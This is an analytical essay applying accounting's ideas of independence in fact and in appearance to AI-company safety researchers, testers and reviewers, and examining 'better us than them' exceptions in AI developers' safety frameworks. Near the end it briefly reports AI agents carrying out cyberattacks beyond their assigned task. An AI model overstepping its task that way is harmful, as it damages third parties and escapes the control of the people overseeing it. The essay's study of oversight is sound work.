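# Independence in Fact and in Appearance for Safety Staff Inside AI Companies

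## What auditors mean by independence, and whom it concerns at an AI company

Auditor independence means that the people who check a company's accounts must be unbiased and must also look unbiased to those who rely on the audit. Accountants call the first independence in fact and the second independence in appearance. Outsiders can make the same two demands of safety staff at companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Safety staff here means the employees who build safety measures, test models for danger, or review the results and advise on release.

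A hypothetical safety researcher has two weeks to advise whether her company's new model is safe enough to release. In testing, the model failed most of the tasks that would show it could help a beginner break into a computer network, but it completed several of them once a colleague gave it better tools. The researcher joined the company because she believes advanced AI will arrive more safely if this company succeeds. She owns shares in it, and most of her friends work there. She advises releasing the model. Her advice may be correct and based on the evidence alone, but readers of her report can't see how she reached it.

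### Two kinds of independence

The definitions used here come from the code of ethics that the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes for the profession worldwide. *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the rulebook of the professional body ACCA, reproduces the current edition. The code calls independence in fact "independence of mind", which means being able to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. An auditor needs both, and *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a leaflet from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), states that independence of mind "is not enough".

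This third party is hypothetical. The accountant imagines a person who weighs all the relevant facts that the accountant knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, and asks whether that person would probably reach the same conclusion. The imagined person need not be an accountant but must understand the work well enough to judge it impartially. This test is more lenient than public opinion because it excludes uninformed suspicion. Its weakness is that the person whose independence is in question applies it. A researcher who does not regard her own conviction as a possible bias is unlikely to include it among the relevant facts.

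*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites a later review panel, which reported that the council of the American accountants' institute had noted by 1932 that auditors must appear objective as well as be independent in fact. In 1933 and 1934 Congress passed laws requiring outside audits of publicly traded firms, so investors had to depend on auditors they would never meet. Half a century later, the Supreme Court held that accurate accounts were not enough unless the public also saw them as accurate.

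The American regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the reasoning most fully in 2000. Under its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, direct evidence of bias is enough to show that an auditor is not independent. Such evidence is rare, since people can generally assess a state of mind only from outward facts. So an auditor also fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant circumstances would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The SEC had two aims, which it described as overlapping but not identical: unbiased audits, and investors' confidence that audits are unbiased. It answered the objection that people would apply an appearance test subjectively by saying that the test depends on what reasonable, informed investors would conclude, not on "what anyone might think under any circumstances".

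The SEC wrote the rule in response to the growth of consulting fees. Management advice and similar services brought in about half the revenue of the five largest accounting firms by 1999, up from 13 per cent in 1981. The SEC listed nine services as incompatible with auditing the same client and allowed many others if they were disclosed. Moore and colleagues regard this as a retreat from a stronger draft after heavy lobbying by the firms. After Enron collapsed and the reputation of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was ruined, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a public board to inspect and sanction audit firms, put outside directors on companies' audit committees and barred auditors from more kinds of consulting, though not from tax work.

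In the same article, Moore and colleagues judge that the act's changes to auditor independence concern appearance more than fact. They rely on a theory they call moral seduction, that most professionals gradually become biased under pressures they do not notice. Someone who thinks biased auditors are mostly aware of their bias would consider inspections and sanctions more effective.

### Five threats and three steps

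IESBA requires accountants to identify threats to their objectivity, evaluate them, and address any that exceed an acceptable level, meaning the level at which they would probably pass the third party test. Several modest threats can add up to a serious one. An accountant can address a threat by removing its cause, applying a safeguard, or declining the work. A safeguard is a specific action that reduces the threat to an acceptable level, and a common one is to have a knowledgeable person from outside the team review the work. General conditions such as a whistleblowing policy affect how serious a threat is in the first place, but they are not safeguards.

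The researcher in the opening case would first list her shares, her friendships and any part she had in building the model. She would then ask, for instance, how much of her wealth the shares represent. After that, she could sell the shares, have someone without shares redo the assessment, or step aside.

The code sorts threats into five categories. The auditing examples below follow ACCA's text; those from AI companies are illustrations.

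| Threat | The risk | In an audit | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Money or another personal interest sways the judgment | An accountant owns shares in the client | A reviewer's shares will rise in value if the model ships on time |
| Self-review | Someone fails to judge properly work that they or their colleagues did | An accountant reports on how well a financial system operates after installing it | A researcher assesses safety training that her own team designed |
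| Advocacy | Promoting a party's position undermines the promoter's objectivity about it | An accountant lobbies for legislation on a client's behalf | A researcher who has defended the company's safety rules in public judges whether a model meets them |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the judge too sympathetic or too accepting | An accountant's close relative is a director of the client | A reviewer checks the test results of an old friend |
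| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure deters someone from judging objectively | A superior makes a promotion depend on accepting an improper accounting treatment | A tester expects to lose her place on the next project if she asks for a delay |

Intimidation can be milder than the table suggests. IESBA's examples include an accountant who feels pressured to agree with a client because the client knows more about the subject. A reviewer who questions the engineers who trained a model is often in that position, even when nobody makes a threat. Self-review also covers earlier work by anyone in the same firm or employing organisation, not just the reviewer's own.

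The code does not give belief its own category. A researcher's conviction that her company's success makes the world safer overlaps with advocacy when she promotes the company, and with familiarity when she trusts colleagues because they share it. The conviction itself fits better under the code's separate heading on bias, where IESBA lists confirmation bias (giving more weight to evidence that agrees with what one already thinks) and groupthink. To counter these, IESBA suggests expert advice, training, and consulting other people who will challenge the judgment. The researcher may not get much of a challenge if she consults colleagues who joined the company for the same reason she did.

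### Why an employee needs a different standard

The researcher would not qualify as an independent external auditor, whatever her report contained. An audit team may not include anyone who, during the period under audit, was a director or officer of the client or an employee with significant influence over its accounts. Her shares would also disqualify her on their own, because IFAC cites a financial interest in an audit client as a case where no safeguard is enough.

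Her salary would also be a problem. When one publicly traded client supplies more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it signs. After five such years, it must normally give up the client. An employee typically gets all her earned income from her employer. Audit firms are also barred from charging a fee that depends on the result of the audit, but the value of the researcher's shares may well depend on whether the model is released.

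None of these rules turns on what she concluded. They would exclude her just as firmly if she had advised a delay.

The code is less strict with accountants who work inside companies. They may own shares in their employer and receive bonuses, but the code treats both as self-interest threats that need managing. They may also promote their employer's position, which usually creates no advocacy threat as long as their statements are neither false nor misleading. If no other remedy for a threat works, the last resort is to resign.

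Internal auditors are the closer model for safety staff because they too take a salary from the organisation whose work they judge. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) requires individual auditors to be objective, which the institute defines as having "an unbiased mental attitude". Independence applies to the internal audit department and means freedom from conditions that would stop it from doing its job without bias. To secure that freedom, the head of internal audit reports directly to the board, which authorises the head's appointment and removal and meets the head without senior management present. The head often reports to the chief executive for day-to-day administration.

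The institute's warning signs are managers who withhold records, press auditors to change findings, or cut the budget until the work becomes impossible. Pay can also affect independence, and the institute cautions against basing an auditor's evaluation mainly on the opinions of the managers under review. Internal auditors must disclose any impairment "in fact or appearance", and they may not give assurance on activities for which they were recently responsible. If an impairment is unavoidable, the head of audit can reassign the auditor, narrow the scope, or have someone outside the organization do the work.

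An AI company could copy most of this. A reporting line to the board would change who can dismiss the researcher, which affects intimidation and her fear of losing her salary, but it would not change her shares, friendships or convictions.

Another answer is to hand the judgment to outsiders. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. They want outside auditors with deep access to confidential information. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models from outside, so they have an interest in the proposal. Even under their scheme, insiders' judgment still matters for now. They grade audits by how much confidence each can support, and at the lower grades, which include the best current practice, the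 auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. They do not consider the two highest grades feasible yet.

### Three safety jobs

The threats fall unevenly on safety staff, because the name covers three jobs.

Some staff build safety measures: they train a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, or write filters to catch what the training misses. When someone asks them whether those measures work well enough, the main threat to their independence is self-review. Advocacy may be nearly as serious, since a team that has argued for its method inside the company has a position to defend. IESBA counts designing and maintaining a client's internal controls as a management responsibility, which an audit firm may never take on for an audit client.

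Testers try to find out what a model can do. Their results depend on judgment, even though they look like measurements, because a tester decides how many attempts to allow, which tools to supply and how long to continue after a failure. A tester who hopes for a low score can stop early in good faith. Familiarity is likely to be the greatest threat to testers' independence, because they need regular help from the engineers whose model they are testing. Those engineers' greater expertise can also subtly intimidate them. The self-review threat is slight as long as testers had no hand in building what they test, but it grows if they also vouch for their own results. One of IESBA's examples of self-review is an accountant who prepared the original data behind the records under examination.

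Reviewers compare the test results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. They then advise whoever decides on release. Their advice can delay a release by months, so self-interest and intimidation are the most serious threats to their independence. Reviewers also face an advocacy threat if they draft the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and risks. Belief can influence review more than testing, because judging whether a model is "safe enough" requires someone to decide which way to count the doubt that remains after the tests are scored.

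One person may do all three jobs, particularly in a small team. Dividing them among different people helps, but less than it seems to, because IESBA defines self-review broadly. A reviewer who is close to the person who did the work also creates a familiarity threat.

### When fact and appearance come apart

Imagine four people who each advise that the same model is safe enough.

An outside tester is independent in fact and in appearance if she follows the evidence and has no shares in the company, no friends there and no earlier part in its work.

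The second is the researcher from the opening case, if she would have written the same words about a rival's model given the same results. She is independent in fact but not in appearance. The Institute of Internal Auditors recognizes that others may perceive an impairment where none has occurred.

The third is a reviewer who has sold his shares, reports to a committee of the board and files every disclosure on time. For years he has also believed that the company must stay ahead of its competitors, and he reads each doubtful result in its favour without noticing. A third party who knew how he thinks would fail him, but he passes because those applying the test can consider only facts that somebody has recognised as relevant. In auditing, Moore and colleagues fear this combination of apparent independence and actual bias most. They argue that independence in appearance alone has tended to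 widen the gap between what investors expect of a company with a clean audit report and what then happens to it.

The fourth is independent neither in fact nor in appearance. He is a manager with a bonus tied to the release date, and he cut a troubling finding after his superior complained about it.

All four people could make identical recommendations. An outsider could use share registers, reporting lines and work histories to judge how independent each person appears. To judge whether each is independent in fact, the outsider would need to know what that person would have recommended, given the same results, if the model had come from a company they had no stake in and did not believe in. A single release decision would not reveal this.

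## Whether sincere belief in a mission can compromise judgment

How often a reviewer who appears independent is biased without noticing depends on how bias works. Economists who study auditing have mostly treated bias as a decision in which the auditor knows what the accounts show and chooses whether to report it. Psychologists have argued that bias usually begins earlier, while the auditor is forming an opinion, so he honestly reports a conclusion he should not have reached. This disagreement affects the choice of remedies, and it matters even more when the reviewer is motivated by a cause rather than money.

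### Bias as a choice

In the economic model, an auditor weighs what he would gain by approving false accounts against what he would lose if he were caught. Suppose keeping a client is worth $1 million to him and regulators have a 5 per cent chance of catching him. Any penalty above $20 million then makes honesty the better choice, because 5 per cent of $20 million is $1 million. Regulators can encourage honest audits by raising the penalty or inspecting more often.

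The accounting profession relied on this reasoning in 2000, when the SEC proposed to restrict the consulting that firms could do for their audit clients. The AICPA (2000), the American accountants' institute, pointed out that an audit client is expensive to take on but then pays fees year after year. A firm that compromised one audit would risk its reputation, and with it the fees from all its other clients. It could also be sued. Philip Laskawy, a retired chairman of Ernst & Young, made a similar case in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*. He granted that large consulting fees might look like a conflict of interest, but thought partners would generally refuse to approve anything improper to keep them.

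Reputation has not always had that much force. Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* describes firms that kept important clients after serious trouble. KPMG remained eligible for federal contracts after a record fine over tax shelters in 2005, and the insurer AIG kept rehiring PwC after it had settled lawsuits with AIG's shareholders. An economist could reply that these penalties were too small, because a firm that expects to keep its clients whatever happens has little to lose.

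Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, argue that the threat of punishment is often a weak deterrent to slanted judgment. The reward is usually immediate and certain, while the punishment is distant and may never come, and people respond much more weakly to distant, uncertain events. A fine can even backfire if people treat it as a price. When a day-care centre began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Moore and Loewenstein still think sanctions can work if they are severe and carry a clear moral judgment.

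All of this assumes that the person knows she is misreporting. A penalty for lying will not change the report of a safety researcher who sincerely believes that a model is safe.

### Bias that builds up unnoticed

Moore and colleagues, who proposed moral seduction theory, think most professionals who slant their conclusions believe them. They accept that some auditors are deliberately corrupt. Regulators found, for instance, that Arthur Andersen had conspired with its client Waste Management to hide accounting data. But Moore and colleagues think such cases are the exception.

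The process starts with selective scrutiny. Moore and Loewenstein, borrowing from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, write that people ask "Can I believe it?" when they want to believe something and "Must I believe it?" when they don't. For example, a researcher who hopes a model is safe might record its failure on a hacking test and move on. If the model passes a similar test, she might ask whether the tools were realistic, whether the task had leaked into the training data and whether a colleague gave too many hints. A careful tester should ask these questions, but asking them only about unwelcome results creates bias.

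People are also more willing to accept a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. Moore and colleagues think this weakens audits, because an auditor mostly approves or rejects accounts that the client has prepared. A reviewer at an AI company is in much the same position when the team that built the model gives her a draft risk assessment to sign.

Small concessions can lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues describe a hypothetical auditor who, in the first year, lets a client keep a barely permissible accounting practice. In the second year the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would cast doubt on his earlier decision. In the third year he approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, he and the client are committing deliberate fraud by hiding what they have done. He would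 have refused to join a cover-up at the start, but each step was only a little worse than the one before.

If a reviewer accepts a borderline result for one AI model, a slightly worse result for its successor will look like a small change from something she has already approved. To object, she would have to explain why she did not object last time.

Finally, people find reasons for what they have already decided. Having to explain a decision can make them more careful, but Moore and colleagues argue that this depends on the audience. When professionals know what their clients or superiors want to hear, they tend to shift towards that view and then collect arguments for it. They think more self-critically when they must answer to people whose expertise they respect and whose opinions they cannot guess. Safety staff can easily guess the opinions of the managers they report to if those managers'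 faith in the company's mission is well known.

Moore and Loewenstein try to explain why people fail to notice any of this. They argue that self-interest tends to work automatically while professional duty takes deliberate thought, so people are more likely to follow self-interest when their attention is taken up. In one experiment they cite, people memorising a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad more often than those memorising two digits. Choosing a snack is very different from judging a set of accounts, and Moore and Loewenstein do not claim that their explanation fits every person or every conflict. But it suggests that a reviewer with a close deadline and a pile of test logs will find it hard to notice her own bias.

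### The claim that independence is impossible

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein used this psychology to argue that even the most honest auditors cannot stay objective as long as the companies they audit hire, pay and dismiss them. Appeals to integrity and threats of punishment would do little, because both address the moment when an auditor reports a judgment, and the bias has usually shaped that judgment by then.

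Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein listed features of auditing that make the bias worse, most of which have counterparts at an AI company. An auditor knows the managers who would suffer from an unfavorable report but cannot identify the investors who would suffer from a false one. A safety researcher likewise knows the colleagues whose launch she would delay but not the people a dangerous model might harm. Objecting has immediate bad consequences, while those of wrongly approving come later, if at all. Companies usually deteriorate gradually, which gives auditors time to get used to small faults. Accounting standards are often vague enough to support the convenient answer, and "safe enough" is an even vaguer standard.

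Mock lawsuits provide important evidence about mission belief because they show that bias can arise without a reward. Participants gained nothing from a slanted prediction, but playing the plaintiff or the defendant was enough to produce one.

"Impossible" is still too strong. Experiments of this kind show that people's judgments are biased on average, but some people may still judge fairly, and most may judge clear cases correctly. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein conclude that biased auditors make marginal decisions in the client's favour. They also limit their claim to the arrangements of the time, so a different way of hiring and paying auditors might make independence possible.

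The SEC cited the article when it proposed its restrictions on consulting, and Arthur Andersen (2000), then one of the five largest accounting firms, answered it at length. The firm quoted Don Kleinmuntz, a business professor, who thought the article oversimplified the auditor's self-interest. Because auditors were banned from charging fees that depend on an audit's result, the current fee was not at stake. Even if each client posed only a tiny risk of a lawsuit, the total risk to a firm with many clients was also large, which gave its leaders a reason to supervise individual auditors closely.

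Andersen also argued that audits are done by teams, so reviewers, outside consultations and the firm's own experts could correct one person's bias. It cited an experiment by the accounting professor Ron King in which belonging to a group cancelled the self-serving bias. That result is less reassuring for an AI company than it was for Andersen, because the group in the experiment had a goal that opposed the bias. If a whole team believes that the company's success makes the world safer, pressure to conform may reinforce each member's bias.

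Andersen's own history also weakens its argument. In its letter, the firm said a group of specialists helped keep its conclusions accurate and objective. Moore and colleagues report that people at the highest levels of the firm overruled the Professional Standards Group's recommendations about the Enron account. One scandal cannot settle which theory is right, because Andersen's leaders may have gambled that nobody would find out, or they may have persuaded themselves that the accounts were acceptable.

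The AICPA objected that nobody had shown a link between consulting and failed audits, even though regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers had strong reasons to look for one. It added that the difficulty of seeing into an auditor's mind did not excuse the lack of evidence, because courts often infer a person's state of mind from the facts. Moore and colleagues compare this demand for proof with asking whether smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer. Auditors who don't know they are biased will not leave a written admission of it.

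Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein have a point that auditors can be biased without knowing it, but this makes their theory hard to refute from individual cases. An auditor's sincere denial fits it as well as a confession would fit the economic account, which treats bias as a choice. Comparing many judgments is a better test. If bias is a choice, it should vanish when people are paid to be accurate and gain nothing from a slant, but they cite experiments in which it persisted.

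Some accountants found the idea obvious. When a later experiment reported that even an imaginary client distorted auditors' judgment, an Accounting Today columnist doubted in *Paper's findings not new to profession* that many in the profession "needed a Harvard professor" to explain it. The debate has continued, though. CPA Academy's *How Independence and Commercialism Can Coexist* points to two opposing articles on unconscious bias that *The CPA Journal* published in 2020 and 2021.

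Psychologists do not fully agree on how to deal with conflicts of interest. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein urged the SEC to eliminate the conflicts instead of pursuing better training and stronger sanctions. Writing with Moore in 2004, Loewenstein still put eliminating conflicts first but hoped that training might make professional duty as automatic as self-interest.

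### Whether a shared mission is a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest normally means that a professional's personal interest conflicts with her duty. Moore and Loewenstein note that the two often coincide, as when the best treatment for a patient is also good for the doctor. A safety researcher who believes in her company's mission seems to be another such case, because her job is to help prevent a catastrophe and she wants to prevent one.

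But her duty as an assessor is only to say how dangerous one particular model is. Because she believes in the mission, she also sees the company's survival as a means to safety. If her finding delays a release, the company may lose revenue, staff and influence. Someone without her belief would see that as a commercial loss, but she also sees it as a setback for the cause she joined the company to serve, and she may lose money on her shares as well.

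The belief also makes the bias harder for her to notice. A reviewer who catches herself hoping for a bonus has an obvious reason to distrust her own judgment, but one who hopes to make the world safer has no such obvious reason. Moore and colleagues predict that people are more likely to lapse when they can still see themselves as moral, and believing in a good cause makes that especially easy.

It helps to separate how dangerous the model is from whether releasing it would do more good than harm, because someone who believes in the mission can easily confuse the two questions. Suppose the researcher writes that the model could help a beginner attack a computer network and that she would release it anyway. Her managers can accept her finding and reject her advice. But suppose she favors release, perhaps because she thinks a less careful rival would release something similar, and this has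 lowered her estimate of the danger. Her managers then have no way to separate her finding from her advice.

There is a good case that a safety researcher's belief in the mission does not show whether she will be lenient or strict. Her faith in the company may make her lenient, but she probably joined because she thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that fear may make her stricter than an outsider who has never taken the danger seriously. Her belief in the mission also gives her a reason to be cautious, since a disastrous release would destroy it.

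People who believe in the mission also tend to know the systems best. Auditors similarly defended consulting for their clients by arguing that it taught them how those clients worked. Andersen cited an official review panel, which found that consulting had improved at least a quarter of the audits it studied where the auditor had also provided services other than tax advice. Andersen had a large financial interest in that finding. Still, Moore and colleagues accept that the people with the most expertise often have the most at stake, and that removing every conflict of interest would mean giving up too much, but they argue that expertise does not make people impartial. A company that excluded everyone with strong views about AI safety might get assessors who were less biased but worse at finding dangers.

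The economic account gives another reason to trust a believer inside the company. If her managers share her aim of avoiding a catastrophe, she gains nothing by misleading them, because they need to know how dangerous the model is to make the decision she wants. But a regulator who does not share her faith in the company might block a release she considers worthwhile, so she has a motive to make the published system card more reassuring than the internal report. If bias is a choice, then, belief in the mission mainly makes the company's public statements less reliable. The internal report would be less reliable too if moral seduction theory is right, because she will have slanted her finding before she shows it to anyone.

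American government auditing standards list a "bias threat", which avoids the dispute over the word "interest". Training slides from the Virginia accountants' society, VSCPA (2024), quote it as the threat that an auditor's "political, ideological, social, or other convictions" will lead to a position that is not objective. The AICPA's list of threats, shown beside it in the slides, has no such entry. The government's definition fits belief in a mission well because it does not require the auditor to gain anything. It also covers opposing convictions. An assessor who thinks that no company should be building these systems may treat every doubtful result as proof of danger.

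On balance, belief in a company's mission should count as a threat to independence in fact, though it may not always make people lenient. The evidence is indirect. Research on auditors mostly concerns money and close ties to clients, and few auditors have probably believed that a client's profits would help prevent a catastrophe. The best reason to think the research also applies to safety staff is the finding that people become biased merely by taking a side.

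If sincere belief in a mission can compromise judgment, then Bazerman and Loewenstein's remedy of eliminating the conflict of interest is hard to apply. A company can't make a researcher stop believing in its mission the way it can make her sell her shares. It would have to give the judgment to someone else, who would have convictions of her own.

### What a verdict tells an outsider

An outsider who reads that a model has passed its safety review usually can't tell whether the reviewer was biased. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this uncertainty weakens the review as evidence that the model is safe, even when the reviewer is unbiased.

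Suppose that 20 per cent of new models are unsafe, and that two assessors each review 1,000 models, 800 safe and 200 unsafe. An unbiased assessor passes 95 per cent of the safe models and, because tests miss things, 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. A loyal assessor is just as sincere but gives the company the benefit of the doubt, and she passes 98 per cent of the safe models and 50 per cent of the unsafe ones. The unbiased assessor therefore passes 800 models, of which 40 (5 per cent) are unsafe, while the loyal assessor passes 884, of which 100 (about 11 per cent) are unsafe.

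| Assessor | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed | Chance that a passed model is unsafe | Chance that a failed model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 760 | 40 | 5% | 80% |
| Loyal | 784 | 100 | 11% | 86% |

The unbiased assessor passes 800 models, of which 40 (5 per cent) are unsafe. The loyal assessor passes 884, of which 100 (about 11 per cent) are unsafe. An outsider who thinks the assessor is equally likely to be either must pool the two groups. Of the 1,684 models passed, 140 are unsafe, so the outsider has to assume a risk of about 8 per cent.

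An unbiased assessor therefore can't fully reassure anyone who doesn't know that she is unbiased. If a regulator would accept a risk of up to 7 per cent, her approval should be enough, but a regulator who doesn't know this about her will reject the model. Her judgment is already as good as it can be, so she could fix this only by changing what the regulator believes about her.

Independence in appearance is informative because a regulator can use a reviewer's visible ties to estimate how likely she is to be biased. Suppose a reviewer has shares and friendships in the company, and the regulator therefore puts the chance that she is loyal to it at 80 per cent. Her approval then leaves a risk of about 10 per cent. If the company replaces her with someone who has no such ties, and the regulator puts the chance of loyalty at 20 per cent, the risk after approval falls to about 6 per cent, which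 is low enough for the model to go ahead. This inference is only as reliable as the link between visible ties and actual bias. If the replacement has no shares but believes in the company just as strongly, the regulator has become more confident without good reason.

A loyal assessor's verdict of "unsafe" is more reliable than an unbiased assessor's. She fails 100 unsafe models and only 16 safe ones, so her warning is right about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for his. Outsiders should take her objections especially seriously, because she has to overcome her own inclination to make them. They should be less reassured when she does not object, because she passes 60 unsafe models that the unbiased assessor would have stopped.

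A believer may also be stricter than an unbiased assessor. If a strict believer passes 90 per cent of safe models and only 10 per cent of unsafe ones, a model she approves has a less than 3 per cent chance of being unsafe, the lowest of the three. But if an outsider can't tell whether a believer is strict or loyal and thinks both equally likely, that chance is about 7 per cent, because 100 of the pair's 120 approvals of unsafe models come from the loyal assessor.

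## "Better us than them" as a reason to find a model safe enough

A reviewer may have a serious argument for giving her company the benefit of the doubt. If the company holds a model back, a less careful competitor may take the lead and put the world in more danger than the release would have. People can accept this argument without being greedy, and at least two leading developers have written versions of it into their safety frameworks.

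The best argument for "better us than them" starts with the fact that no company can stop AI development by stopping its own. Customers, investors and researchers tend to go wherever the best models are, so a company that pauses loses income and influence while its competitors keep working. A careful company in the lead can pay for safety research, show that safeguards are affordable and get governments to listen, but it can do much less of this once it has fallen behind. The argument concludes that if someone is going to build dangerous systems anyway, it is better for cautious people to build them first.

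Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI gives up its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he also called it reckless to build AI too fast. He wrote that Anthropic's answer was to start a "race to the top" by building carefully, succeeding commercially and getting companies to compete on safety.

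### How the argument entered safety frameworks

Anthropic at first refused to excuse the risks of its own models by pointing to other companies' models. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would judge a model's danger as if no other advanced AI systems existed, because taking rivals' models into account could start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

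By May 2025, Anthropic had added a broader exception in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The company still promised to pause training if a model needed stronger security than it had in place. But it might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including its own share, and press the American government to regulate.

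Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The reasoning about rivals now appears in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which describes a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

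Anthropic has replaced its old pause commitment with promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Without that evidence, neither promise requires it to delay, so it is freer to proceed when it knows less about its competitors.

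In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit, as it said it already could under version 3.0. By July it had gone slightly further, saying in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither promise applies. This helps a reviewer who wants a delay, but it isn't a rule that her managers would break by going ahead.

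OpenAI adopted a more limited clause in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and sought comment from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. OpenAI later wrote, in a document on its legal duties, that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

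OpenAI's condition about overall risk is stricter than Anthropic's 2025 footnote because it rules out even a small increase. If five developers each justify adding a little risk on the grounds that the other four already do, the total can become large even though no single decision looks unreasonable.

### What a reviewer has to estimate

The argument compares the danger of going ahead with the danger of holding back. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if the company proceeds. Let q be the chance that holding back hands the lead to a rival, r the risk if it does, and s the risk if it does not. The company should proceed if

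p < q·r + (1 − q)·s.

The right-hand side is the bar, the highest risk the company may accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks a rival has an 80 per cent chance of taking the lead, with a 10 per cent risk if it does and a 2 per cent risk otherwise. The bar is then 8 per cent plus 0.4 per cent, or 8.4 per cent, and she would approve a model whose risk she puts at 5 per cent. But if she thinks a rival has only a 30 per cent chance of taking the lead and would bring a 6 per cent risk, the bar falls to 3.2 per cent, and she would reject the same model even though she still puts its risk at 5 per cent.

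| Chance that a rival takes the lead | Bar if the rival's risk is 10% | Bar if the rival's risk is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

When the rival's risk is 10 per cent, the decision on a model with a 5 per cent risk changes at q = 37.5 per cent. A reviewer who estimates q at 35 per cent would refuse the model and one who estimates it at 40 per cent would approve it, yet nobody can estimate how competitors will behave that precisely.

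The bar is a weighted average of r and s, so it lies between them. If a model is riskier than the world would be with no rival in the lead (p is above s), the argument can support releasing it only if r is higher than p. So the reviewer has to believe that a rival's lead would be more dangerous than her own company's.

She must also count everything that happens after the release as part of p, including what the rival does next. A careful company makes the world safer by going first only if its lead changes what other developers do. Suppose the rival will release its 10 per cent model whatever she advises, and the risks from the two models are independent. Holding back leaves a risk of 10 per cent. Releasing her company's 5 per cent model as well raises the total to 14.5 per cent. Her company would break even only if its lead cut the rival's risk to about 5.3 per cent, perhaps because the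 rival copied its safeguards or a government required them.

### Why this is an advocacy threat

Testing can measure how often a model completes a hacking task, but not whether the company that built it is more responsible than its competitors. The company tells recruits, customers and governments that it is, and the reviewer may have said so in public herself. If she has to rely on that claim to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, her role as the company's advocate directly affects her judgment.

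She also has poor evidence for the comparison. She knows her company's safeguards in detail but sees those of its rivals mostly through system cards, published policies and what friends in the industry tell her. This could make her too harsh on her employer, since she hears about its mistakes and not theirs. But she chose to work there, probably because she thought it more careful than the alternatives, and she may own shares that would lose value if it fell behind. A lower opinion of its rivals lets her accept more danger from its models.

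Colleagues who suspect that a tester stopped too early can rerun the safety test, but they have no similar way to check an estimate of what a competitor would have done. A reviewer can therefore bias her advice through that estimate even if she reads every test result correctly.

Reviewers at rival companies can use the same argument against each other. Suppose two companies each have a model whose true risk is 5 per cent. Reviewers at each company judge their own model correctly but believe the other's carries a 10 per cent risk, and they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the other company will go ahead. Both groups calculate a bar of 8.4 per cent and approve their own model, believing that this reduces the danger. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is now almost 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if both companies had waited.

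### Whether rivals' conduct is fixed

In the calculation, q is something the reviewer can only predict, but companies can influence how their rivals behave. Amodei publicly tried to do so in September 2026, when he wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments changed his mind. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents of this kind could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce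 the danger.

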